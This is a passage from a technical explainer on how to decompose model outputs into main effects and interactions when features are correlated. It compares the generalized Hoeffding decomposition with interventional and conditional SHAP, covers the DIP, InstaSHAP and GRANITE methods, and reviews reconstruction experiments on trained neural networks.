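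It remains to show that these functions can represent every f, and in a stable way. In an orthonormal basis, every function has one expansion, and its mean square equals the sum of its squared coefficients. The functions ξ are not orthogonal, but Ferrere and colleagues prove that they form a Riesz basis, which is the next best thing. A Riesz basis is what we get by applying a linear map to an orthonormal basis, provided that neither the map nor its inverse can enlarge functions without limit. Every function still has exactly one expansion, and there are positive constants C_min and C_max such that

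C_min · Σ a² ≤ E[ (Σ a·ξ)² ] ≤ C_max · Σ a²

for any coefficients a. Small errors in the coefficients thus cause only small errors in the function, and small errors in the function only small errors in the coefficients.

The map starts from products of Legendre polynomials, which form an orthonormal basis for uniformly distributed features, and multiplies the part of a function that belongs to S by 1/p_S. The bounds on p keep these multipliers between two positive constants, so the map can enlarge a function only by a bounded factor. The map is also invertible. Multiplying a function of the features in S by 1/p_S gives another function of the same features, which can have components for S and its subsets but not for any other set. We can therefore recover the original parts in sequence, starting with the largest sets, as when solving a triangular system of equations.

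The possible components for S are then the combinations of the functions ξ_S. A function of the features in S is a possible component if its product with p_S integrates to zero over each of those features separately. This description follows almost directly from the definition of hierarchical orthogonality. The substantial result is that the functions ξ_S for all subsets S together form one stable basis, so we can find the components by estimating coefficients.

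This theorem does not cover the normal distribution in the product example, because its density is not bounded away from zero. Rescaling each feature separately, for instance by squeezing it into the interval from −1 to 1, does not help, because the ratio of the joint density to the product of the individual densities stays the same and still comes arbitrarily close to zero. Quadratic main effects also occur with non-normal features. For example, the density (1 + θx₁x₂)/4 on the square from −1 to 1 satisfies the theorem's assumption whenever |θ| is below 1, and under this density the product x₁x₂ has the main effects (θ/3)(x₁² − 1/3) and (θ/3)(x₂² − 1/3).

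In practice the densities are unknown. Ferrere and colleagues estimate them from data, replace values below a small threshold to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and fit the coefficients by least squares. They have no results yet on how fast these estimates converge. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls the computation for dependent inputs a difficult and open problem, except for ensembles of decision trees, which the TreeHFD algorithm can handle.

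### One output, three explanations

Sharing each generalized component equally among its features gives a third set of scores, in addition to those of interventional and conditional SHAP. For the product with ρ = 0.5, the output at the input (2, 1) is 2 and the average output is 0.5, so each method divides a difference of 1.5 between the two features.

The interventional values of x₁ alone, 2 · E[X₂], and of x₂ alone are both 0. The conditional values are ρx₁² = 2 and ρx₂² = 0.5. In the generalized decomposition, the main effects are 0.4 · (4 − 1) = 1.2 and 0.4 · (1 − 1) = 0, and adding the constant 0.5 gives values of 1.7 and 0.5.

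| | Interventional | Conditional | Generalized Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ known | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| x₂ known | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Score of x₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |

Each score averages a feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In the last column, x₁ adds 1.2 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, for an average of 1.35. Feature x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, for an average of 0.15.

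Conditional SHAP assigns x₂ a value of zero because x₂ = 1 is the value predicted from x₁ = 2, and knowing only that x₂ = 1 leaves the expected output at 0.5. Yet changing x₂ from 1 to 0 would lower the output from 2 to 0.

For this model the three methods differ in a single number. At any input, the score of x₁ is

φ₁(x) = (x₁x₂ − ρ)/2 + w · (x₁² − x₂²)/2

where w is 0 for interventional SHAP, ρ for conditional SHAP and ρ/(1 + ρ²) for the generalized decomposition. The score of x₂ has the opposite sign in front of w. Under weak correlation the generalized scores are therefore close to the conditional ones, despite the different reasoning behind them. The three methods agree whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same absolute value, and where the values differ, the last two move credit toward the feature with the larger one if ρ is positive.

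### Separating interaction from dependence

Correlated components also complicate any ranking of features by variance, because the variance of f now includes covariances between components. Chastaing and colleagues define a component's sensitivity index as its variance plus its covariances with the other components, divided by the variance of f. The indices add up to 1. In the product with ρ = 0.5, each main effect has a variance of 0.32, and their covariance is 0.08. Each main effect therefore has an index of (0.32 + 0.08)/1.25, or 32%, and the interaction has the remaining 36%. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) interprets the variance part of a main effect's index as the feature's own contribution and the covariance part as the contribution due to its dependence on other features.

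König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, apply the same idea to measures of predictive power. They define v(S) as the variance in an outcome Y explained by the best possible prediction from the features in S. Two groups of features can explain more variance together than the sum of what each explains alone, because they interact, or less, because they carry the same information. A single score for each feature combines these effects, which can even cancel out.

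König and colleagues give an example with two normal features and Y = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂. The first case has no interaction or correlation (c = 0 and ρ = 0), and the second has both (c = √6 and ρ = 0.5). In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance and the two together explain all of it. Any method that uses only these numbers, including Shapley values, therefore gives the same answer in both cases.

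To tell such cases apart, they find the best approximation to Y of the form g₁ + g₂, where each term uses one group of features, and call what remains of the best prediction h. This h is a pure interaction between the groups, and for two single features it is the generalized Hoeffding interaction. Their DIP decomposition (for "disentangling interactions and dependencies") then states that

v(both) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − Var(E[g₁ | X₂]) − Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) − 2·Cov(g₁, g₂)

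The first term on the right is the gain from interaction. The next two measure how well each group can predict the other's effect, and so how redundant the groups are. The last is the covariance term, which depends on whether their effects tend to move in the same direction. For the product with ρ = 0.5, the two features together explain 0.25 more than the sum of their separate contributions. Interaction adds 0.45, while redundancy subtracts 0.04 and covariance subtracts 0.16.

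A negative covariance turns the last term into a gain, so correlated features can explain more variance together than the sum of what they explain separately, even if they don't interact. In another of their examples, homework adds four points to a student's exam result and a review session adds two, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because the benefit of the session and the effect of the missing homework cancel exactly. But if we already know whether a student did the homework, also knowing attendance raises the explained variance from 2.25 to 3.

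König and colleagues applied DIP to LOCO, which measures how much predictive power a model loses without a feature. In wine quality data, citric acidity scored close to zero although it was one of the best predictors on its own, because other features, mainly volatile acidity, could replace it. Residual sugar scored high mainly because of how it combines with density. Sugar makes wine denser, but the two have opposite effects on quality, so each hides the other's effect until both are known. In the California house price data, most of the LOCO scores for longitude and latitude came from interactions.

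DIP describes the relationship between features and outcome in the data, but replacing Y with a model's output makes it describe that model instead. It is practical because it compares only two groups at a time, and each comparison takes three extra model fits, however large the groups are.

### What survives correlation

If the generalized Hoeffding decomposition exists and is unique, it preserves three kinds of model structure that the standard one preserves for independent features.

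If f uses only the features in a set U, we can decompose it using those features alone, because the conditions in the theorems carry over from the full set of features to any subset. Setting every component that involves an unused feature to zero then gives a valid decomposition with respect to all d features. Since the decomposition is unique, this is the decomposition of f. For f(x) = x₁ with a correlated second feature, the generalized scores are therefore x₁ and 0, whereas conditional SHAP gives ρx₂/2 to the second feature, which the model ignores.

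Now suppose f has order k, meaning that it is a sum of pieces that each use at most k features. By the previous argument, each piece has components only for sets of its own features, so none of its components has order above k. Adding up the decompositions of the pieces gives a valid decomposition of f. Since that decomposition is unique, f has no component of order above k.

In an additive model, the case k = 1, each main effect is the model's own curve minus its average, however the features depend on one another. In the running example x₁ + x₁x₂, the linear term stays intact in the main effect of x₁, and only the product adds quadratic terms. The data can therefore change the shapes of the main effects in models with interactions, but not in additive models. The same is true of interventional SHAP, where the product x₁x₂ gives x₁ a main effect with slope E[X₂], but there the correlation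 between x₁ and x₂ only shifts the curves up or down.

With independent features, dropping the high-order components leaves the best low-order approximation to f. With dependent features, this can fail even when there are only three. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with mean 0, let x₃ be a noisy copy of their product that has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and let f = x₁x₂. The complete decomposition contains only the interaction between x₁ and x₂, so x₃ does not appear. But a least-squares fit restricted to main effects would use x₃ to explain at least 81% of the variance of f, and would explain none of it without x₃. So the guarantee about unused features applies to the complete decomposition, but not to an estimate that stops at low order, such as the one Ferrere and colleagues compute.

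Near-collinearity causes the same problem here as in interventional SHAP. The model 11x₁ − 10x₂ is additive, so its generalized components are 11x₁ and −10x₂ even when ρ = 0.9999 and its output is nearly the same as x₁. The two features then have sensitivity indices of about 1,077% and −977% under the definition of Chastaing and colleagues. This is consistent with the theorems, whose stability constants get worse as dependence grows. For two normal features, the components' total mean square can be up to 1/(1 − |ρ|) times that of f, or 10,000 times at ρ = 0.9999.

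At ordinary levels of correlation, however, the generalized decomposition is much more stable than the interventional one. With ρ = 0.3 the factor is only 1.4, whereas interventional scores for normally distributed features can be arbitrarily large relative to the model's outputs at any nonzero correlation. This is because the generalized components, like conditional scores, depend only on the outputs for inputs that follow the data distribution. The stability is less impressive given the bounded-density assumption, which requires every combination of values in the box to occur at some minimum rate.

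| Property | Interventional | Conditional | Generalized Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused features absent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Additivity kept | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum order kept | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapes independent of the data | Only in additive models, up to a constant | No | Only in additive models, up to a constant |
| Evaluated only on the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stable under near-collinearity | No | Yes | No |

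## Tests on trained neural networks

The properties in this table are those of exact decompositions. For a trained network, an analyst has to estimate the components from a limited number of outputs and usually leaves out interactions among more than two features. We need experiments to find out how much of a real network the estimate describes and how much computation it takes.

### What the experiments measure

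Most of the experiments report a reconstruction R², the share of the variance of the network's output that the estimated components reproduce. It does not measure how well the network predicts, so a poor network can still have a high reconstruction R².

A high R² also doesn't show that the components are the right ones. The sum (x₁ + 5x₂) + (x₁x₂ − 5x₂) reconstructs the running example perfectly, although its main effect of x₂ is spurious. SHAP scores add up to the output at every input, so their R² is 1 by construction. We therefore cannot use R² to judge whether SHAP or a decomposition explains the network better.

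Recovering known components is a stricter test. The researcher picks a function whose components can be calculated from a formula, runs the method and compares the resulting curves with the known ones. This works only for artificial functions, models with their components built in, or inputs so few that they can all be listed.

Many papers instead check whether a decomposition agrees with SHAP. Agreement is weak evidence that either method is faithful, because both can make the same error. The two methods can also disagree when both are correct, as in the running example, where the main effect of x₂ is 0 and its SHAP score is x₁x₂/2.

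### Known components

The most direct test of the generalized decomposition for continuous features comes from Ferrere and colleagues. It has three features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with a correlation of 1/6 between any two. The function ignores x₃. Its main effects, which they define through Legendre polynomials, simplify to

f₁(x₁) = 5x₁³ − 5x₁ and f₂(x₂) = 3x₂² + 2x₂ − 1

and it also has an interaction between x₁ and x₂. From 10,000 inputs, the estimator recovered both curves closely and gave x₃ a curve near zero. KernelSHAP, applied to the same formula, did about as well. So did TreeSHAP and the decomposition algorithm TreeHFD, both applied to boosted trees trained on the data, and two kinds of additive model.

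Every method passes, but the test may be too easy, because the correlations are low and the interaction accounts for only about 7% of the variance of f. The unused feature, x₃, is also a weak test. Learning x₃ shifts the expected value of f₁ by −x₃/3 and that of f₂ by x₃/3. These shifts cancel, so conditional SHAP gives x₃ almost no credit, although its correlation with the other features would normally lead to some. Even an exact conditional score for x₃ would never exceed about 0.05, while the output has a standard deviation of about 2. The test therefore cannot distinguish methods that give unused features no credit from methods that do.

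A harder version uses normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, mapped to the interval from −1 to 1. Their density violates the assumption of the Riesz-basis theorem, but the estimates still followed the known curves, and the estimate for x₃ stayed near zero. In both versions, the function being explained is a formula rather than a trained network.

A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so its generalized main effects are known. They are the model's own curves, shifted by constants. Ferrere and colleagues trained such models on three data sets and then decomposed them as if they were black boxes. The estimates reproduced practically all of the variance on two data sets but only 94% on California house prices. An additive model has no interactions, so the missing 6% is estimation error, for example from limiting each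 curve to ten polynomials. When the same estimator leaves part of an ordinary network unexplained, we therefore can't assume that the rest is interaction.

SHAP estimates can be tested against exact values when the features are categorical and every combination can be listed. The Nursery data set, about applications to nursery schools, has eight such features and 12,960 combinations. Each combination occurs once, so the features are independent. In their paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on this data set and computed the network's complete Hoeffding decomposition in 54 seconds. Splitting each term equally among its features then gives the exact SHAP scores. KernelSHAP, using 200 rows of data as its baseline, differed from these scores by a root mean square of up to 0.21 for a single feature and class. The difference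 must come from KernelSHAP's estimation and would be large if the outputs are probabilities, though Ferrere and colleagues treat the comparison as a successful check.

### Six networks on tabular data

The components of an ordinary network are unknown, so only reconstruction and agreement can be tested. Ferrere and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units on six public data sets. The score in the table is the accuracy or R² of the network's own predictions, depending on the task.

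| Data set | Rows | Features | Network's score | Components | Candidate terms | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 8 | 0.85 | Up to pairs | 1,857 | 0.91 |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 0.81 | Main effects | 81 | 0.88 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 0.85 | Main effects | 141 | 0.94 |
| Electrical grid stability | 10,000 | 12 | 0.98 | Up to pairs | 1,105 | 0.95 |
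| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.73 | Up to pairs | 741 | 0.99 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 0.91 | Main effects | 811 | 0.89 |

The candidate terms are the basis functions whose coefficients the estimator has to find. With d features, M polynomials per feature and components of up to K features, their number is

Σ from k = 0 to K of C(d, k) · M^k

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For 8 features and 10 polynomials this gives 81 terms for main effects, 2,881 with pairs and 58,881 with triples. For the 81 features of the superconductivity data it gives 811, then 324,811, then more than 85 million. Pairs alone would have meant about 15 times as many coefficients as there are rows.

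The estimator therefore first selects a subset of the terms, using a criterion that penalizes extra ones, then fits their coefficients. On a laptop, the whole procedure took between 0.13 seconds for the house-price network and 5.7 seconds for the bicycle network. It only has to run once, and explaining another input then requires only evaluating the components at that input, whereas KernelSHAP starts again for each input. To limit KernelSHAP's computation, Ferrere and colleagues explained at most 5,000 inputs per real data set and cut the baseline sample from 200 rows to 50 on three of the six real data sets.

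The high R² on the diabetes data is more likely due to the network being almost additive than to memorization. The diagnostics from Ferrere and colleagues show no sign that any pair of inputs contributed even 1% of the network's variance. Memorization could still have played a part, because the estimator could choose from 741 terms to fit 768 outputs, and R² was measured on the same rows. It is probably not the whole explanation, since the same candidate terms reproduced only 85% of the variance of a boosted-tree model.

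For half of the networks in the table, the decomposition includes only main effects. With correlated features, the best additive fit can differ from the main effects of the complete decomposition, so a high R² in these rows doesn't guarantee that the curves are the main effects of the generalized Hoeffding decomposition. Where pairs were included, Ferrere and colleagues checked purity, which requires an interaction to be uncorrelated with the main effects of its own features. The largest correlation they found was 0.09 for the bicycle network and 0.007 for the grid network. They didn't try to estimate the densities accurately because, they argue, a rough trend is enough for purity. They say the main limitation is that the estimator has no statistical theory yet. The curves therefore have no confidence bands, and there is no rule for how many polynomials to use.

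Ferrere and colleagues also argue that reproducing all of the variance isn't a desirable goal. SHAP has to distribute the whole prediction, which they say makes its plots look noisy. But the vertical spread in a SHAP plot comes partly from interactions, which are as much a part of the network's behavior as the main effects. A decomposition that omits interactions has smoother curves because it leaves out that part of the behavior.

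### Agreement with SHAP

In plots for five of the six data sets, the estimated main effects broadly agreed with the SHAP scores. For the census network, for instance, the curve for age followed the central trend of the scores from both KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP. Theory predicts this agreement for independent features, so it is a useful check on the estimators but not evidence that either explanation is better.

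Ferrere and colleagues also ranked the features of five networks by the average size of their main effects and by the average size of their SHAP scores. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.93 for both KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP. In the bicycle network, however, the day of the week has 2% of the total importance according to the main effects and 10% according to KernelSHAP. The day matters mostly through its interaction with the hour, which the main effects leave out.

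Methods can also produce similar rankings while assigning different amounts of importance to an input. In the house-price network, median income has 22% of the importance by the decomposition's main effects, 19% by KernelSHAP and 11% by Deep SHAP, but the decomposition's ranking has a correlation of 0.976 with each SHAP ranking. The two SHAP estimates for median income differ more from each other than KernelSHAP's does from the decomposition's.

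Ko compared STRIDE with TreeSHAP on ten tabular data sets. STRIDE's reconstruction R² ranged from 0.81, on the data set with the most features (90), to 0.999, and it ran faster than TreeSHAP on nine of the ten. The two methods' rankings correlated at about 0.95 on house prices but only 0.55 on the 90-feature data. Ko says the correlation was low because attributions are unstable when the signal is weak, which is plausible but untested. All the models were random forests with trees of depth 6, so these results don't show how well STRIDE would work on neural networks.

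### Networks that low-order components describe poorly

The six networks above were close to additive, which Ferrere and colleagues give as the reason for the high R². Their experiments on categorical and yes-or-no inputs include networks that were not close to additive. Such inputs have no curve between their values, but the experiments still show how well main effects and pairwise interactions can explain a network's output.

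| Task | Features | Components | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker hands | 10 | Main effects | 0.003 |
| Outcomes of Dota 2 games | 113 | Main effects | 0.36 |
| Recognizing a handwritten 3 | 784 | Main effects | 0.54 |
| Brightness of green fluorescent protein | 233 | Main effects | 0.72 |
| Fitness of variants of protein G | 80 | Up to pairs | 0.66 |
| Speed of matrix multiplication | 40 | Up to pairs | 0.79 |
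| Brightness of another fluorescent protein | 13 | Up to pairs | 0.93 |

The poker network is a transformer that classified 98.4% of hands correctly, and main effects reproduced almost none of its output. Knowing that one card is a seven barely helps predict the value of the hand, which depends on whether the cards match. A second run with 5,000 terms included interactions, and Ferrere and colleagues divided each interaction equally among the ranks and suits involved in it. The ranks were about ten times as important as the suits, in line with the rules of poker. Attention rollout, which traces a transformer's attention weights back to its inputs, spread importance much more evenly. This result favors the decomposition over attention rollout, but it is little help in judging SHAP, which uses the same equal split.

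For the handwritten digits, Ferrere and colleagues converted each pixel to black or white and explained the probability that a network with two hidden layers assigned to the digit 3. The main effects used 674 terms and took 10 seconds. R² rose to 0.77 with 2,500 terms, 0.83 with 5,000 and 0.86 with 10,000, and the 10,000-term run took 15 minutes. Because the active pixels form more than 200,000 pairs, they searched only for interactions between neighboring pixels. This shortcut depends on the layout of an image, so it can't be used on a table of unrelated measurements.

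In one example the image was an 8. After the equal split, the pixels on its right side, which a 3 would also have, raised the probability of a 3, and the pixels that close the loops on the left lowered it. This explanation makes sense to a human reader, which doesn't prove that it is faithful to the model, and the largest decomposition still missed 14% of the variance.

The protein and matrix results come from the paper on yes-or-no features. The 13-feature protein data contain all 8,192 possible combinations, so the features are independent and the components are orthogonal. Main effects and pairs together reproduced 93% of the network's variance, so nearly all of the remaining 7% must lie in interactions of three or more features. For green fluorescent protein, main effects reproduced 97% of the variance of a boosted-tree model but only 72% of the network's. The network also predicted better,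 with an R² of 0.72 against 0.59, which suggests that it had learned interactions that the trees missed. If that pattern is common, more accurate models will be harder to summarize with a few curves.

Ferrere and colleagues compared these decompositions with KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP on one random test input from each of the paper's four data sets that had a neural network. The scores looked alike, even where features depended on each other. Four inputs are far too few to estimate how often the methods differ, and for the 13-feature protein, theory already guarantees that exact scores would agree.

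### Building the components into the network

If a model is built as a sum of components, an analyst can read the curves directly from it without estimation error, but this restriction can reduce predictive accuracy. Ferrere and colleagues report scores for ordinary networks, neural additive models and explainable boosting machines. An explainable boosting machine is a generalized additive model (GAM) made of small trees, here with ten selected pairs of features.

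| Data set | Ordinary network | Neural additive model | Boosting machine with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Electrical grid stability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Excluding interactions reduced performance most on the grid data, and allowing pairwise interactions recovered more than half of that drop. On the other two data sets, the model with pairwise interactions performed better than the ordinary network.

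Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, train a GAM whose components also produce SHAP scores. An ordinary GAM learns only from complete inputs, so during training it can shift effects between a main effect and an interaction without changing its predictions. InstaSHAP hides features at random. For each input x it draws a set S of visible features and adds up only the components whose features are all visible. It then penalizes the squared difference from the conditional value function:

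( v(x; S) − Σ over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k of g_T(x_T) )²

Here g_T is the component for the features in T, and k is the order of the GAM. InstaSHAP draws each set of s features, out of d, with probability proportional to 1/[C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], the same weighting as Kernel SHAP. In the running example, hiding x₂ forces the main effect of x₁ to match x₁, and hiding x₁ forces the main effect of x₂ to be 0. The interaction then has to contain the product. After training, one pass through the model gives the components, and dividing each one equally among its features gives the scores.

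Enouen and Liu compared InstaSHAP with FastSHAP, which trains a network to output all the scores of an input directly. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the true scores more closely throughout training. But when features are correlated, InstaSHAP's components are those of conditional SHAP, so an unused feature can have a main effect.

In predicting demand for bicycle rentals, an additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, an ordinary network left 6.6%, and a GAM with low-order interactions left 6.2%. In predicting which of seven tree types covers a plot of land, the additive model was right 72.4% of the time, the network 80.4%, and the GAM with interactions 82.2%. Since the GAM with interactions did slightly better than the network on both tasks, there may be no need to use a black box and explain it afterward for tables like these.

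Enouen and Liu derive a practical test from such comparisons. If a GAM without interactions can match a network's accuracy, or imitate its predictions, they consider SHAP scores for that data set generally trustworthy. Imitation is the better criterion, because two models can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. But even perfect imitation doesn't guarantee that the conditional SHAP scores they use are trustworthy, because these scores can be nonzero for features that an additive model doesn't use. Enouen and Liu themselves prove that conditional SHAP fully represents a class of models only if the models' conditional decompositions have no interactions, and that this condition is stricter than additivity when features are correlated. The test works better for interventional SHAP, whose scores recover every additive model.

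### Dividing the inputs into regions

Splitting the data until low-order components are enough also avoids high-order ones. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions in which different explanation methods agree. It grows a small decision tree, choosing each split to minimize the difference between two explanations within the resulting regions.

The choice of explanations to compare determines what the splits remove. Any difference between a feature's pure and full effects comes from its interactions. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, with independent features, the average squared difference equals the gap between the upper and lower Sobol' indices, summed over the features. Agreement between these two effects therefore means that the network's interactions within the region are small. Comparing conditional with interventional effects instead produces regions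 where the dependence between features matters less.

If x₂ in the running example can only be −1 or 1, a single split on x₂ is enough to make all the methods agree in both regions, because the model is 0 in one and 2x₁ in the other.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on bicycle rentals with boosted trees, random forests and a neural network. They found the regions on the training data and measured disagreement on the test data. For the network, the difference between full and pure effects fell to 26% of its original size with up to two regions, 10% with four and 3% with eight. The difference between conditional and interventional curves fell to 37%, 15% and 11% with the same limits.

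Much of these large reductions could come from slicing alone. Suppose x₂ in the running example is instead uniformly distributed with variance 1, so that no value marks a natural boundary. Cutting its range into two, four and eight equal parts still reduces the average squared difference to 25%, 6% and 2% of its original value, because x₂ varies less within each part. The location of GRANITE's splits is better evidence that it found real structure. For the boosted trees, it separated working days from days off, and the effect of the hour peaked at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on days off.

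Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth effects may need too many regions for the explanation to be readable. The method can use fewer splits by stopping once only pairwise interactions remain. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of data points, so they used 1,000 points to compute the explanations they plot.

### Images, language and users' questions

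Almost all of these networks are small and take tables as input. Enouen and Liu point out that researchers have hardly studied how much image and language models need interactions between inputs. They used photographs of 200 bird species to compare ResNet-50, a standard image network, with versions that add up separate contributions from small parts of the image.

| Model | Correct species | Correct family |
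|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Sum over blocks of 2 × 2 patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Sum over blocks of 3 × 3 patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |

Enouen and Liu take the gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network. Enlarging the blocks from four patches to nine hardly helped, which suggests that recognizing birds requires combining distant parts of an image. But the additive versions were trained separately, and no one decomposed ResNet-50 itself. The lower accuracy of these models could also come from an architecture that is harder to train, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge.

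For images and text, explanation methods usually treat a patch or a word as a single feature that is either present or hidden. A component then has one value for each combination of present and hidden parts, instead of the curve that makes a decomposition informative for age or income. Only the list of interactions remains, as in the film review where "but" changed sign. The network's response to a hidden patch or word may also depend on what the researcher puts in its place.

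None of these experiments tests whether a decomposition helps someone answer a question about a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this for SHAP by using the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and did little better than guessing. A fair comparison would use the estimated components for the same task, by adding up all the components that involve the feature, checking whether the sum rises as the feature increases from its value at x, and then running the network to see whether the output rises too. Even with a reconstruction R² of 0.9, the omitted part of the output could still reverse the answer at many inputs, and the published figures don't show how often it does.
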